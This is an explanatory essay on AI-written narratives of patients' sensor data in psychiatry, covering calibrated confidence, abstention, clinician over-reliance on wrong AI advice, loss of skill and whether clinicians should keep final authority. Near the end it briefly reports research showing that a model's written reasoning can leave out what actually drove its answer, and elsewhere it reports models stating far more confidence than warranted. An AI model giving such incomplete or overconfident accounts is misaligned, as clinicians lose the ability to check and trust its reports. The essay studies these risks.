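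Phi-4, one of these two models, seems to have consistently mistaken "erm" for a sign of anxiety. Hesitation is common in the spontaneous speech of older people, and the speakers' median age was 62. When speech-recognition software dropped some of the hesitations from the transcript, Phi-4's anxiety estimates became slightly more accurate in two of three versions.

Similarly, five runs could all attribute Ruth's fortnight at home to depression because none of them had information about her ankle.

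### Probabilities, repeated runs and permission to abstain

The most direct remedy is to give a probability with each inference. Clinics that already collect questionnaires could easily check these probabilities by taking 100 narratives with a 70% probability of worsening depression and counting how many of the patients reported it.

Besides being calibrated, the probabilities have to be higher for patients who have suicidal thoughts than for those who don't. A system that gave every patient in the LENS study an 8.7% chance of suicidal thoughts would be perfectly calibrated for the group but useless for deciding whom to ask first.

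Developers can also use the probability the model assigns internally to its chosen answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these internal probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence in every model tested, though only slightly for GPT-4o. After Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right answers, Llama's stated confidence averaged 97%, while its internal probabilities averaged 28%. But OpenAI didn't make internal probabilities available for GPT-5. These probabilities also suit multiple-choice answers better than narratives, because the probability of the next word is not the probability that a claim about the patient is true.

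Training can also help. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small image-reading models to state better-calibrated confidence, which cut their calibration error by at least 60% without making them less accurate. Nobody knows yet whether this would carry over to sensor data.

Repeated runs can reveal an unstable answer. If the model rates Ruth as worse in three of five runs and stable in the other two, the summary should report the split. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also recommends rewording the prompt, since an answer that depends on the prompt's phrasing is fragile too. Both checks take more computing time, and neither can reveal an error that every run shares, as with Ruth's ankle.

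Developers can also let a system abstain, or give no answer, when the evidence is too weak. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) added an "abstain" option to medical exam questions and, separately, removed facts needed to answer them. Adding the option generally made models much more uncertain, while removing the facts had a far smaller effect. This suggests that developers should always offer the option, but that models may not use it in the right cases.

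When a model should abstain depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Under the scoring rule in the *I-CALM* (2026) prompt, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which beats abstaining only when p is above 0.7. If a wrong answer lost 4 points, the threshold would be 0.88. Ordinary accuracy scores give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so guessing never lowers the score.

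Abstaining also has drawbacks. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) reports that a company's question-answering system had to withhold 30% of its responses to reach 95% precision. Hurwitz and colleagues found that people with depressive symptoms wore their devices on fewer days, so a system in mental health care that abstains when data are sparse could do so most often for these patients, who may most need attention.

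### Can a summary hedge and still be useful?

Clinicians could reasonably object that a summary full of "may", "might" and "possibly" wastes their time. If every sentence has a hedge, readers learn to skip the hedges, and "may" can mean a 25% chance or an 80% one.

But most of a narrative doesn't need hedging. In the paragraph about Ruth, only the inference about her mood needs a qualification:

> On the 12 of 14 nights that were recorded, Ruth slept about 70 minutes less per night than in the previous two weeks. She walked less, spent more time at home and used her phone less often. Worsening depression could explain this, but so could an injury or illness. The clinician could ask what kept her at home.

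This version is 11 words longer than the original, and it gives the psychiatrist a question to ask. If the developer has tested the system on similar patients, a probability could replace "could explain this". Symptoms that the sensors can't measure need only one fixed line, such as "These data do not show guilt, appetite or suicidal thoughts", instead of a separate hedged guess about each.

The objection is right about some systems. If the data support only perhaps a 45% chance that a patient's anxiety has worsened, many clinicians would find an honest summary of little use. Firmer wording would make the summary easier to read but no more informative. Boie and colleagues also cite evidence that when LLM answers express uncertainty, people rely less on the ones they shouldn't trust.

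## Over-reliance: how clinicians respond when the AI is wrong

If Ruth's psychiatrist reads in an AI summary that her depression is getting worse when she has only sprained her ankle, the mistake does no harm as long as the psychiatrist asks why she has been staying in. But a psychiatrist who believes the summary could raise her dose of antidepressants, which might hurt her. Researchers have tested how often doctors follow wrong advice from AI, though mostly outside psychiatry.

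### Reliance, trust and anchoring

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and people can have one without the other. A psychiatrist who distrusts AI may still act on a summary at the end of a long clinic because they have no time to open the record. Reliance is justified when accepting the output is the better choice, as it usually is when software averages 14 nights of sleep. Clinicians under-rely on AI when they reject or ignore an output that would have improved the decision.

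Anchoring, the pull of the first piece of information on later judgements, can lead to over-reliance even in someone who means to keep an open mind. If the psychiatrist has read "worsening depression" before Ruth walks in, her tired face may look like confirmation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. Summaries meant to be read just before an appointment, like those from LENS, always present the AI's view before the clinician sees the patient that day.

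Most experiments count a decision as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and the doctor followed it. This is easy to measure, but it judges doctors by results. If advice is right nine times out of ten, following it may be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

### Acting on a wrong statement and missing an absent one

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It cites research on older automation, in settings such as aviation, where people acted on incorrect advice and overlooked problems the system failed to flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the same distinction to psychology. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong AI advice despite having contradictory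 information, and an omission error by failing to act because the AI gave no prompt.

Either error could affect Patient B, who slept about three hours on four consecutive nights. The psychiatrist would make a commission error by believing an incorrect summary that B slept well every night, even though B had mentioned being up until dawn. It would be an omission error if the psychiatrist didn't ask about short nights because the summary correctly gave B's average as seven hours.

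Omission is the greater danger with summaries, because a summary must leave things out and the reader sees no statement to doubt. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify for this reason. The clinician reading a drafted note took part in the conversation and may remember what is missing, but nobody at the clinic watched B sleep, so a clinician reading a summary of B's sleep data has no such memory to check it against.

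The psychiatrist can find the four nights only by opening the nightly values or asking B, and both take effort. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people working with AI-suggested annotations were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more when an output is harder to verify.

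Most of the experiments below test only commission errors. Researchers can easily plant a wrong diagnosis and count how many doctors adopt it, whereas testing for omission errors requires them to decide what a good summary should have included.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary medical resources and, if they chose, advice from GPT-4o.

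Half of the physicians received GPT-4o's advice unmodified. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice and sensible next steps.

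The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with error-free advice also did better on their first-choice diagnosis (90.5% compared with 76.1%).

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, they differed by about 28 points on the three with errors. Some physicians may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

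The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice is worse than no advice. Some of the 14 points may be help that the second group didn't get on three cases, rather than harm from the errors. Nor can it show whether the training did any good, because everyone had it. It does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect these physicians. (A separate trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an added safeguard.)

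A radiology experiment found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

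Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The run of correct suggestions at the start is also relevant to sensor summaries. A psychiatrist who has read 30 accurate paragraphs about sleep and steps has good reason to trust the next one on those topics. Those paragraphs are not evidence that a sentence about guilt is accurate, but the psychiatrist may trust it too because the same system wrote it in the same style.

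### When the evidence seems to support a wrong answer

Developers often try to make AI advice easier to check by showing the evidence for it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how doctors respond to this. Their system, CORA, answers questions using passages it finds in dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and cites those passages.

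Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The researchers did not add any errors to the ones CORA made.

Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. CORA's help corrected 110 wrong answers, while 23 right answers became wrong. The published counts also allow a breakdown by whether CORA was right:

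| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

So physicians did better on average with CORA, but worse on the questions it got wrong. In 44 of the 92 decisions on those questions, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and none of the 44 was corrected on a second look. CORA's mistakes account for 17 of the 23 right answers that physicians changed to wrong ones. The other six are puzzling because the physician changed the answer even though CORA had agreed with it.

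Chanda and colleagues measured reliance in two ways. When physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Perfect judgement would score 100% on both measures. Always deferring to CORA would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, so these physicians were clearly using some judgement.

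Much of that judgement seems to have depended on the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no citation seemed to support a wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought one did.

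This comparison is observational, because the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing. Physicians who were unsure of their answer may have been both more willing to change it and more likely to see support in the passages. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may already have been persuaded. The percentages are imprecise because the comparison includes only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%, but this is still well below the interval for the 92%, which starts at 79%.

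The physicians' attention to the citations was reasonable. In cases where only one of the two was right, CORA or the physician, it was CORA 84% of the time if a citation seemed to support it and 67% of the time if none did. But the physicians reacted too strongly, both when a citation seemed to support CORA and when none did.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that the misleading passages were often about the right disease or drug but lacked the specific fact needed to answer the question. Ruth's summary has a similar weakness. Its figures for sleep and walking are correct and relevant to depression, but they don't establish that she is getting worse.

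### Experiments with psychiatrists

The largest relevant experiment in mental health predates today's LLMs. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 89% of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The clinicians saw a recommendation, supposedly from a machine-learning model, in 12 of the 17 scenarios and had no help in the other 5. One in three of the recommendations was deliberately poor.

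Five experts in psychiatric medication had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). The clinicians' average scores were:

| Recommendation | Average score | Confidence in own decision (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 3.67 |
| Good | 0.384 | 3.65 |
| Poor | 0.299 | 3.62 |

Poor recommendations significantly lowered clinicians' scores, while good ones made no significant difference. Across all 12 scenarios with a recommendation, clinicians averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they had scored alone. Their confidence hardly changed, so asking them how sure they were wouldn't have revealed the problem. They rated the poor recommendations as slightly less helpful (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5), but those recommendations still affected their choices.

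Some recommendations came with an explanation. The lowest score, 0.262, was for poor recommendations that listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the prediction. Only this version scored significantly below unaided choices, though the versions didn't clearly differ from one another. As in the CORA study, a list of relevant facts may have made a bad conclusion more persuasive.

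Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. But greater familiarity also went with lower accuracy and higher confidence. Their scepticism seems to have led them to reject good advice as well as bad.

Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, came closest to testing a summary that leaves out information. They showed 83 psychiatrists and residents in Ontario the full notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation, which the researchers attributed either to AI or to the patient's psychiatrist. Two summaries were deliberately bad, and one of these left out the patient's side effects and major sources of stress.

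Participants rated the good summaries 3.60 and the bad ones 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap was much larger for the treatment recommendations, which they rated 3.37 when good and 1.80 when bad. This fits the idea that a missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong instruction. But Maslej and colleagues suggest that participants may have considered a poor summary less harmful than a poor treatment. Psychiatrists can also disagree about what a summary should contain.

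The participants could compare each summary with the full note, which made omissions easier to find than they would be in a summary of sensor data. They also rated summaries lower when they believed AI had written them (3.07 against 3.48), although the text was the same. That looks like distrust rather than over-reliance, but the experiment measured opinions, not treatment decisions, and Jacobs and colleagues had already found that clinicians could rate bad advice lower and still do worse with it.

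A newer study, *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026), measured decisions but didn't include wrong advice. In it, 22 physicians, including 13 psychiatrists, chose an antidepressant before and after seeing simulated predictions of remission and side effects. They changed their choice in 26.3% of cases when the tool showed only the probabilities, 15.8% when it ranked the drugs by weights other psychiatrists had set, and 33.3% when the participants set the weights themselves.

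The study was small and done in 2022, so these differences are tentative. They suggest control over a tool may make doctors more willing to act on it. If so, a summary that lets the psychiatrist adjust the time window or the emphasis could be more useful when the data are sound and more misleading when they aren't. Kleinerman and colleagues couldn't tell which changes were improvements, because the cases had no single right answer.

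*Integrating large language models in mental health practice* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an interview study with 21 specialists in China, lists reliance among the risks of clinicians using LLMs. The interviews record the specialists' opinions but don't show how often over-reliance happens.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

Telling clinicians to disregard the AI whenever its answer differs from theirs would prevent over-reliance, but it would also stop the AI from correcting their mistakes. In the CORA study, this rule would have saved the 17 correct answers that physicians gave up for CORA's wrong ones, but lost all 110 corrections. Physicians rejected correct advice and stayed wrong in 61 cases, more than three times as often as they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Always accepting CORA's answer would have made them right 87.5% of the time instead of 82.6%.

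Counting errors like this treats them all as equal, but some do more harm than others. A needless question about an ankle takes a minute, while overlooking a manic episode can lead to someone losing a job or a marriage. In psychiatry, under-reliance could mean dismissing B's summary when it correctly flags four very short nights, because the last three warnings were false alarms.

Clinicians' judgement can also be wrong. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared LLMs with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated psychiatric interviews, using an expert panel's ratings as the reference. The clinicians tended to infer symptoms that weren't there, while the LLMs more often marked an item as impossible to assess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the newest models, did better than about 64% of the clinicians.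 However, the models worked from conversation transcripts, not sensor data.

Under-reliance seems to be common among doctors. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which access to an LLM did not significantly change doctors' diagnostic scores, although the LLM alone scored well above them.

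Evidence from real clinics also gives some reassurance about over-reliance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots where LLMs drafted replies to patients' messages, clinicians seldom used the drafts and almost always edited those they did use. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers consider this strong evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting what the LLM wrote.

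Neither finding rules out that clinicians accept factual errors. A clinician can fix the tone of a message and leave a wrong fact in place. Comparing whole sets of notes would detect wholesale copying but could easily miss one doctor in fifty accepting a false statement about one patient.

### Loss of skill

Reliance could also change what clinicians can do without AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. They don't specify whether this means 6 percentage points or 6% of the earlier rate, and the drop could have causes other than the AI. Still, it came after only a few months, in a skill the clinicians had presumably practised for years.

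Bengio and colleagues also cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. This is weaker evidence, because people who dislike working through problems may use AI more.

There seems to be no comparable study of psychiatrists who use sensor summaries, and the tumour finding may not apply to them, because spotting a tumour is a perceptual task that a clinician repeats many times a day. The psychiatric skill most at risk is probably taking a history, which includes asking open questions and noticing when an answer doesn't fit. A resident who reads "social withdrawal" before every appointment gets little practice at discovering it, or at discovering a harmless explanation, such as a patient who stayed home to paint a room. An experienced psychiatrist already has these skills and is at less risk of losing them, at least at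 first.

Psychiatrists need to be able to assess patients who won't wear a watch, and to notice when a summary doesn't match the person in front of them. Some other skills can be lost without it mattering, such as averaging 14 nights of sleep by hand, which few psychiatrists need to be able to do.

### What applies to summaries of sensor data

No published trial seems to have given clinicians AI-written summaries of sensor data that contained known errors and then measured what the clinicians decided, so the evidence has to come from related tasks. Most randomised studies of LLM diagnostic support have used written cases or similarly structured tasks rather than live consultations, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

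Wrong advice has misled general physicians, radiologists, dermatologists and psychiatrists, whether it came as LLM text, a suggested category or the name of a drug. It would probably also mislead psychiatrists if it came in a summary of sensor data, such as a paragraph about a patient's sleep.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Several features of the experiments probably make over-reliance look worse than it would be in a clinic. A doctor reading a written case can't question the patient, while Ruth's psychiatrist can learn about the ankle by asking her, and may have known her for years. The researchers also made errors very common, putting them in half of the cases for one group in the Pakistani trial and in a third of the recommendations in the study by Jacobs and colleagues.

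Other differences suggest the opposite. A written case contains the facts that a doctor needs to catch a mistake, but a narrative may be all that the psychiatrist sees of the sensor record. The CORA physicians answered first on their own and then had to rate every citation, so they examined the evidence more carefully than a busy clinician would. CORA was also usually right. The physicians gained about 16 percentage points in accuracy when it was right and lost about 18 when it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to a system that was right only 56% of the time, as OAK-Mind was about depression in the GLOBEM students, their overall gain would have been about 1 point instead of 12. This is a crude comparison between very different tasks, and doctors would probably learn to trust such a system less. But in mental health they might learn slowly, because nobody tells them the right answer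 afterwards.

It is also unclear what following a wrong narrative would look like. In the experiments, doctors ticked an answer or named a drug. A psychiatrist who has read that Ruth is withdrawing might still ask about her fortnight, but with "Have you been avoiding people?" instead of "What kept you at home?" Ruth would say yes because she has seen nobody, even if she had stayed home for another reason.

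Researchers could test this directly. Maslej and colleagues propose using simulated encounters with actors to study how AI tools affect psychiatrists' behaviour. An actor could play Ruth for psychiatrists who had read an accurate summary, one with a wrong inference, one that left out something important, or no summary. The researchers could then count how many in each group found out about the ankle.

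## Final authority: the argument and the objections

Xu and colleagues argue that narratives must augment clinical work instead of serving as standalone diagnostic tools, and that clinical judgement should remain "the final authority for interpretation and intervention". Their two reasons are that LLMs still hallucinate and that automated summaries can hide nuances in the raw data. Both are faults of current systems, so if these were the only reasons, the clinician's authority ought to shrink as the systems improved.

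### What a system does when it "augments" care

"Augment" can cover several roles, and they leave very different amounts of work to the clinician:

| Role | What the system might write about Ruth | What is left to the psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| Describing data | "She averaged 6 hours 10 minutes over 12 recorded nights." | Working out what it means |
| Suggesting a question | "Ask what kept her at home." | Asking, and interpreting the answer |
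| Assessing | "Her depression is getting worse." | Agreeing or disagreeing |
| Deciding | "Increase her antidepressant." | Approving or refusing |

The dispute over final authority is about assessing and deciding, which Xu and colleagues call interpretation and intervention. A psychiatrist doesn't need the final say over an average, because software calculates it better and a psychiatrist who adjusted the figure from memory would probably make it less accurate.

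The roles are easy to confuse in practice. Xu and colleagues call a LENS narrative a behavioural summary, but it reports how severe a patient's guilt or fatigue is, which is an assessment. A clinic that installs such a system to describe data could receive assessments from the first day. Even a pure description, such as patient B's seven-hour average, affects the assessment, because the software or its developer selected which facts to include.

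### Authority on paper and in practice

A clinician has formal authority if the rules require their approval before a reading can affect care. To be able to disagree in practice, the clinician also needs time, a source of information besides the AI-written summary, and freedom to reject the reading without being penalised.

Suppose every summary needs a psychiatrist's approval. One psychiatrist, Lena, reads Ruth's summary just before a half-hour appointment, can open the nightly values and can reject the summary with one click. Another, Omar, approves 40 summaries at the end of a shift, for patients he won't see that week. He sees only the paragraphs, and he has to justify each rejection in writing but not each approval. Spending five minutes on each summary would take him 3 hours and 20 minutes.

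Lena and Omar have the same formal authority, but Lena will probably hear about Ruth's ankle, and Omar has no way to find out about it.

Clinicians have anticipated something like Omar's position. *Health Care Professionals' Views on the Use of Passive Sensing* (Rogan, Bucci and Firth, 2024) reviews ten qualitative studies of what mental health professionals think of sensor data and AI. Participants in several studies asked whether they would be responsible for monitoring the data for signs of risk, since they couldn't respond to a constant stream of it. Some felt overwhelmed as soon as they saw the data.

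### The argument in four premises

The case for giving the clinician final authority can be set out like this:

1. A narrative is indirect evidence about a mental state.
2. Reading it correctly requires the patient's history, circumstances and own account, which the clinician can obtain.
3. Errors in a narrative often can't be seen in the text.
4. Decisions about medication, risk or detention need someone who can be questioned and held responsible.

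If these are true, the clinician should have final authority over the reading.

The premises about indirect evidence, context and hidden errors all concern accuracy. They imply that patients will get better decisions if a clinician has the last word, which is an empirical claim that better systems could make false. The premise about responsibility doesn't depend on whether the clinician or the system is right more often.

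### Most evidence in psychiatry is indirect

Both a narrative and a psychiatrist who notices Ruth's tired face and slow answers infer mood from behaviour. Two psychiatrists may draw different conclusions. Adler and colleagues cite field trials in which pairs of clinicians independently diagnosed the same patients at different visits. Diagnostic reliability was questionable or unacceptable for 9 of the 23 disorders.

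Patients' own accounts vary too. One clinician told Adler and colleagues about a patient who, on the same questionnaire, reported no suicidal thoughts to a research assistant but reported them to the clinician. Some patients can't describe their state at all. In one of the studies Rogan and colleagues reviewed, a participant from a British forensic ward thought sensors would help with patients who are becoming agitated but can't say so.

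So indirectness alone doesn't justify ranking a narrative below a clinician's impression, though on some subjects it does justify ranking the narrative below a careful conversation. Depression is partly a matter of how a person feels, which is why researchers score narratives against patients' answers. Ruth's answer about guilt may be evasive or mistaken, but a step count can't show that. If the narrative conflicts with her answer, her psychiatrist has reason to ask again, but not to overrule her.

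### Why clinicians want questions instead of conclusions

The premise about context has the most support from clinicians. Englhardt and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 read numbers, and also interviewed eight US mental health professionals, six of whom had doctorates in clinical psychology. In a one-hour video call, each looked at 16 charts showing four weeks of a student's data, then read GPT-4's account of the same data and asked the model further questions.

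Most of the clinicians were enthusiastic. They liked lists of concerns with specific dates, such as nights of little sleep, because a date can jog a patient's memory. They saw the most value in exploring the data with a patient during a session, for instance to look for what triggers panic attacks. They didn't want the model to apply diagnostic labels, and one thought it would do less harm "if it provided questions for a therapist to ask" than if it gave conclusions to rely on. They expected to make diagnoses and treatment decisions themselves, based on direct contact with the patient.

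The clinicians also doubted that they would always stick to this. One clinician could imagine reading GPT-4's output in a hurry before a session and thinking, "This is the answer." Another said that she considered circumstances such as family conflict, while the model focused more narrowly on symptoms.

The other interview studies had similar findings. Rogan and colleagues found a general consensus that digital tools might improve practice but shouldn't replace contact between patients and staff. One participant in Adler and colleagues' study said that interpreting sensor data without context would amount to "shots in the dark". Another pointed out that a patient might get up 20 times a night because of anxiety or an enlarged prostate; the sensor record could be identical in both cases.

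These are the views of people whose jobs are at issue, and they don't establish that clinicians read the data more accurately. Some professionals in Rogan and colleagues' review instead expected sensor data and AI to reduce errors and biases in diagnosis. Most of the review's evidence also predates the spread of LLMs, since the last search was in February 2023. The interviews do show what kind of information clinicians think the data lack, but not whether having it makes their judgement better than a machine's. The older evidence on that question is unfavourable to clinicians.

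### Clinical judgement against statistical prediction

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl examined about twenty studies that compared clinicians' judgement with a fixed statistical rule in predicting outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from psychosis. The rule did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one study.

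*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies and reached a similar conclusion. Statistical rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. This is a problem for the premise about context, because clinicians are supposed to get that context from interviews. A likely explanation is that clinicians weigh the vivid impressions from an interview inconsistently, while a rule gives each fact the same weight every time.

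Suicide risk is particularly hard for clinicians to judge. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (2019), a meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues, found that clinicians identified only about three in ten of the people who later harmed themselves. Adler and colleagues also cite evidence that clinicians often fail to notice when patients get worse and tend to prefer their own judgement to research findings.

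But this research supports tested rules, and an LLM-written narrative isn't a tested rule. Researchers had usually fitted the statistical rules to known outcomes, and a rule gives the same answer for the same facts. An LLM may weigh poor sleep heavily in one summary and lightly in the next, much as a clinician might. A developer who wants to rely on Meehl's findings would need to keep the procedure constant and test its predictions on patients like Ruth. OAK-Mind went through a test of this general kind, though only on students and with modest results.

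Statistical rules also do less well at predicting suicide. Belsher and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, found that even models with good overall accuracy were nearly always wrong when they predicted that a particular person would die by suicide, because such deaths are so rare. Clinicians' poor record here is therefore a weak argument for handing the decision to software, but it is a reason to ask what would help the patient now instead of basing care on anyone's prediction alone.

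Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he usually does, but you know he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. Ruth's sprained ankle is almost the same example. However, Meehl thought such cases were rare and that clinicians who looked for them would find too many.

This narrows the premise about context. A clinician may well know a decisive fact that the system lacks, but that doesn't show that the clinician is better at weighing the facts they both have.

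### AI alone against doctors with and without AI

Newer trials support the same point more strongly. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

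The trial didn't test why the physicians gained so little from a model that outscored them. They may have prompted it badly, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. In the second case, final authority was part of the problem, because they used it to reject better answers than their own.

Other designs have helped doctors more. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians were asked what to do for patients instead of what was wrong with them, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, it improved diagnosis whether doctors used it for a first or second opinion. But Bokov and colleagues note that doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone in either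 trial. They add that recent meta-analyses find an average benefit from LLM assistance, with large differences between studies and a substantial risk of publication bias.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the gap has grown. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system that asks for information and orders tests step by step. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these scores:

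| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the comparison group as general physicians. No specialist teams took part, and the study didn't measure what happened to any patients. An internist facing a rare disease would normally call a specialist, so 36% understates what a hospital can do, though the gap is still very large.

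Only a few years ago, the comparison came out differently. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which generative models averaged 52.1% accuracy and did no better than physicians overall and worse than expert physicians. Anyone who defended the clinician's final authority then because doctors were better diagnosticians would need a different argument now.

However, none of these trials measured the contribution that the premise about context attributes to the clinician. Every fact that mattered was either in the written case or supplied by the simulation on request, so the trials compared doctors and the model only on how well they chose and weighed facts.

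### A system that interviews the patient

A system could find out about the ankle by sending Ruth a message asking what had kept her at home. She would probably tell it, and it might find out two weeks before her psychiatrist, who sees her once a month. With access to her medical record as well, it would have much of the history and circumstances that, according to the premise about context, only the clinician has.

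Microsoft is planning a related study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The company hasn't given a start date, and the announced plan isn't about psychiatry.

In mental health care, a patient's answer can depend on who asks, as with the patient who told a clinician about suicidal thoughts but not a research assistant. Some people would tell software less than they tell a trusted therapist, and others might tell it more because it can't look shocked. Psychiatrists in a survey covered by Rogan and colleagues doubted that a machine could read a patient's emotions accurately or recognise someone who was feigning illness. Patients might also give up on care that involved too little human contact. These worries are reasonable, but they are predictions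 about systems and patients, and trials could prove them wrong.

A program that interviews Ruth, interprets her answers and updates its account of her illness is carrying out a psychiatric assessment as well as summarising sensor data. It should have to pass the tests we would want for such an assessment, and good scores on reading step counts wouldn't be enough.

The need for context therefore doesn't go away with better systems. The clinician's position as the only one who can obtain it might.

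### Hidden errors are a problem for the reviewer too

"She has lost her appetite" reads the same whether Ruth said so or an LLM guessed it. Developers could link each sentence to the data behind it, and a second model could flag any sentence without a link. This would expose most wrong figures and the guess about Ruth's appetite.

Visible reasoning has its own risks. Bokov and colleagues cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though a fair number contained errors. They also cite research by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out information that drove its answer. Links also can't reveal facts that are missing from the data.

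Using hidden errors to support final authority raises a deeper problem, because a clinician who has only the text can't see errors that the text doesn't reveal. The possibility of such errors gives Lena a reason to talk to Ruth before accepting the summary, but it also means that Omar's approval is worth very little.

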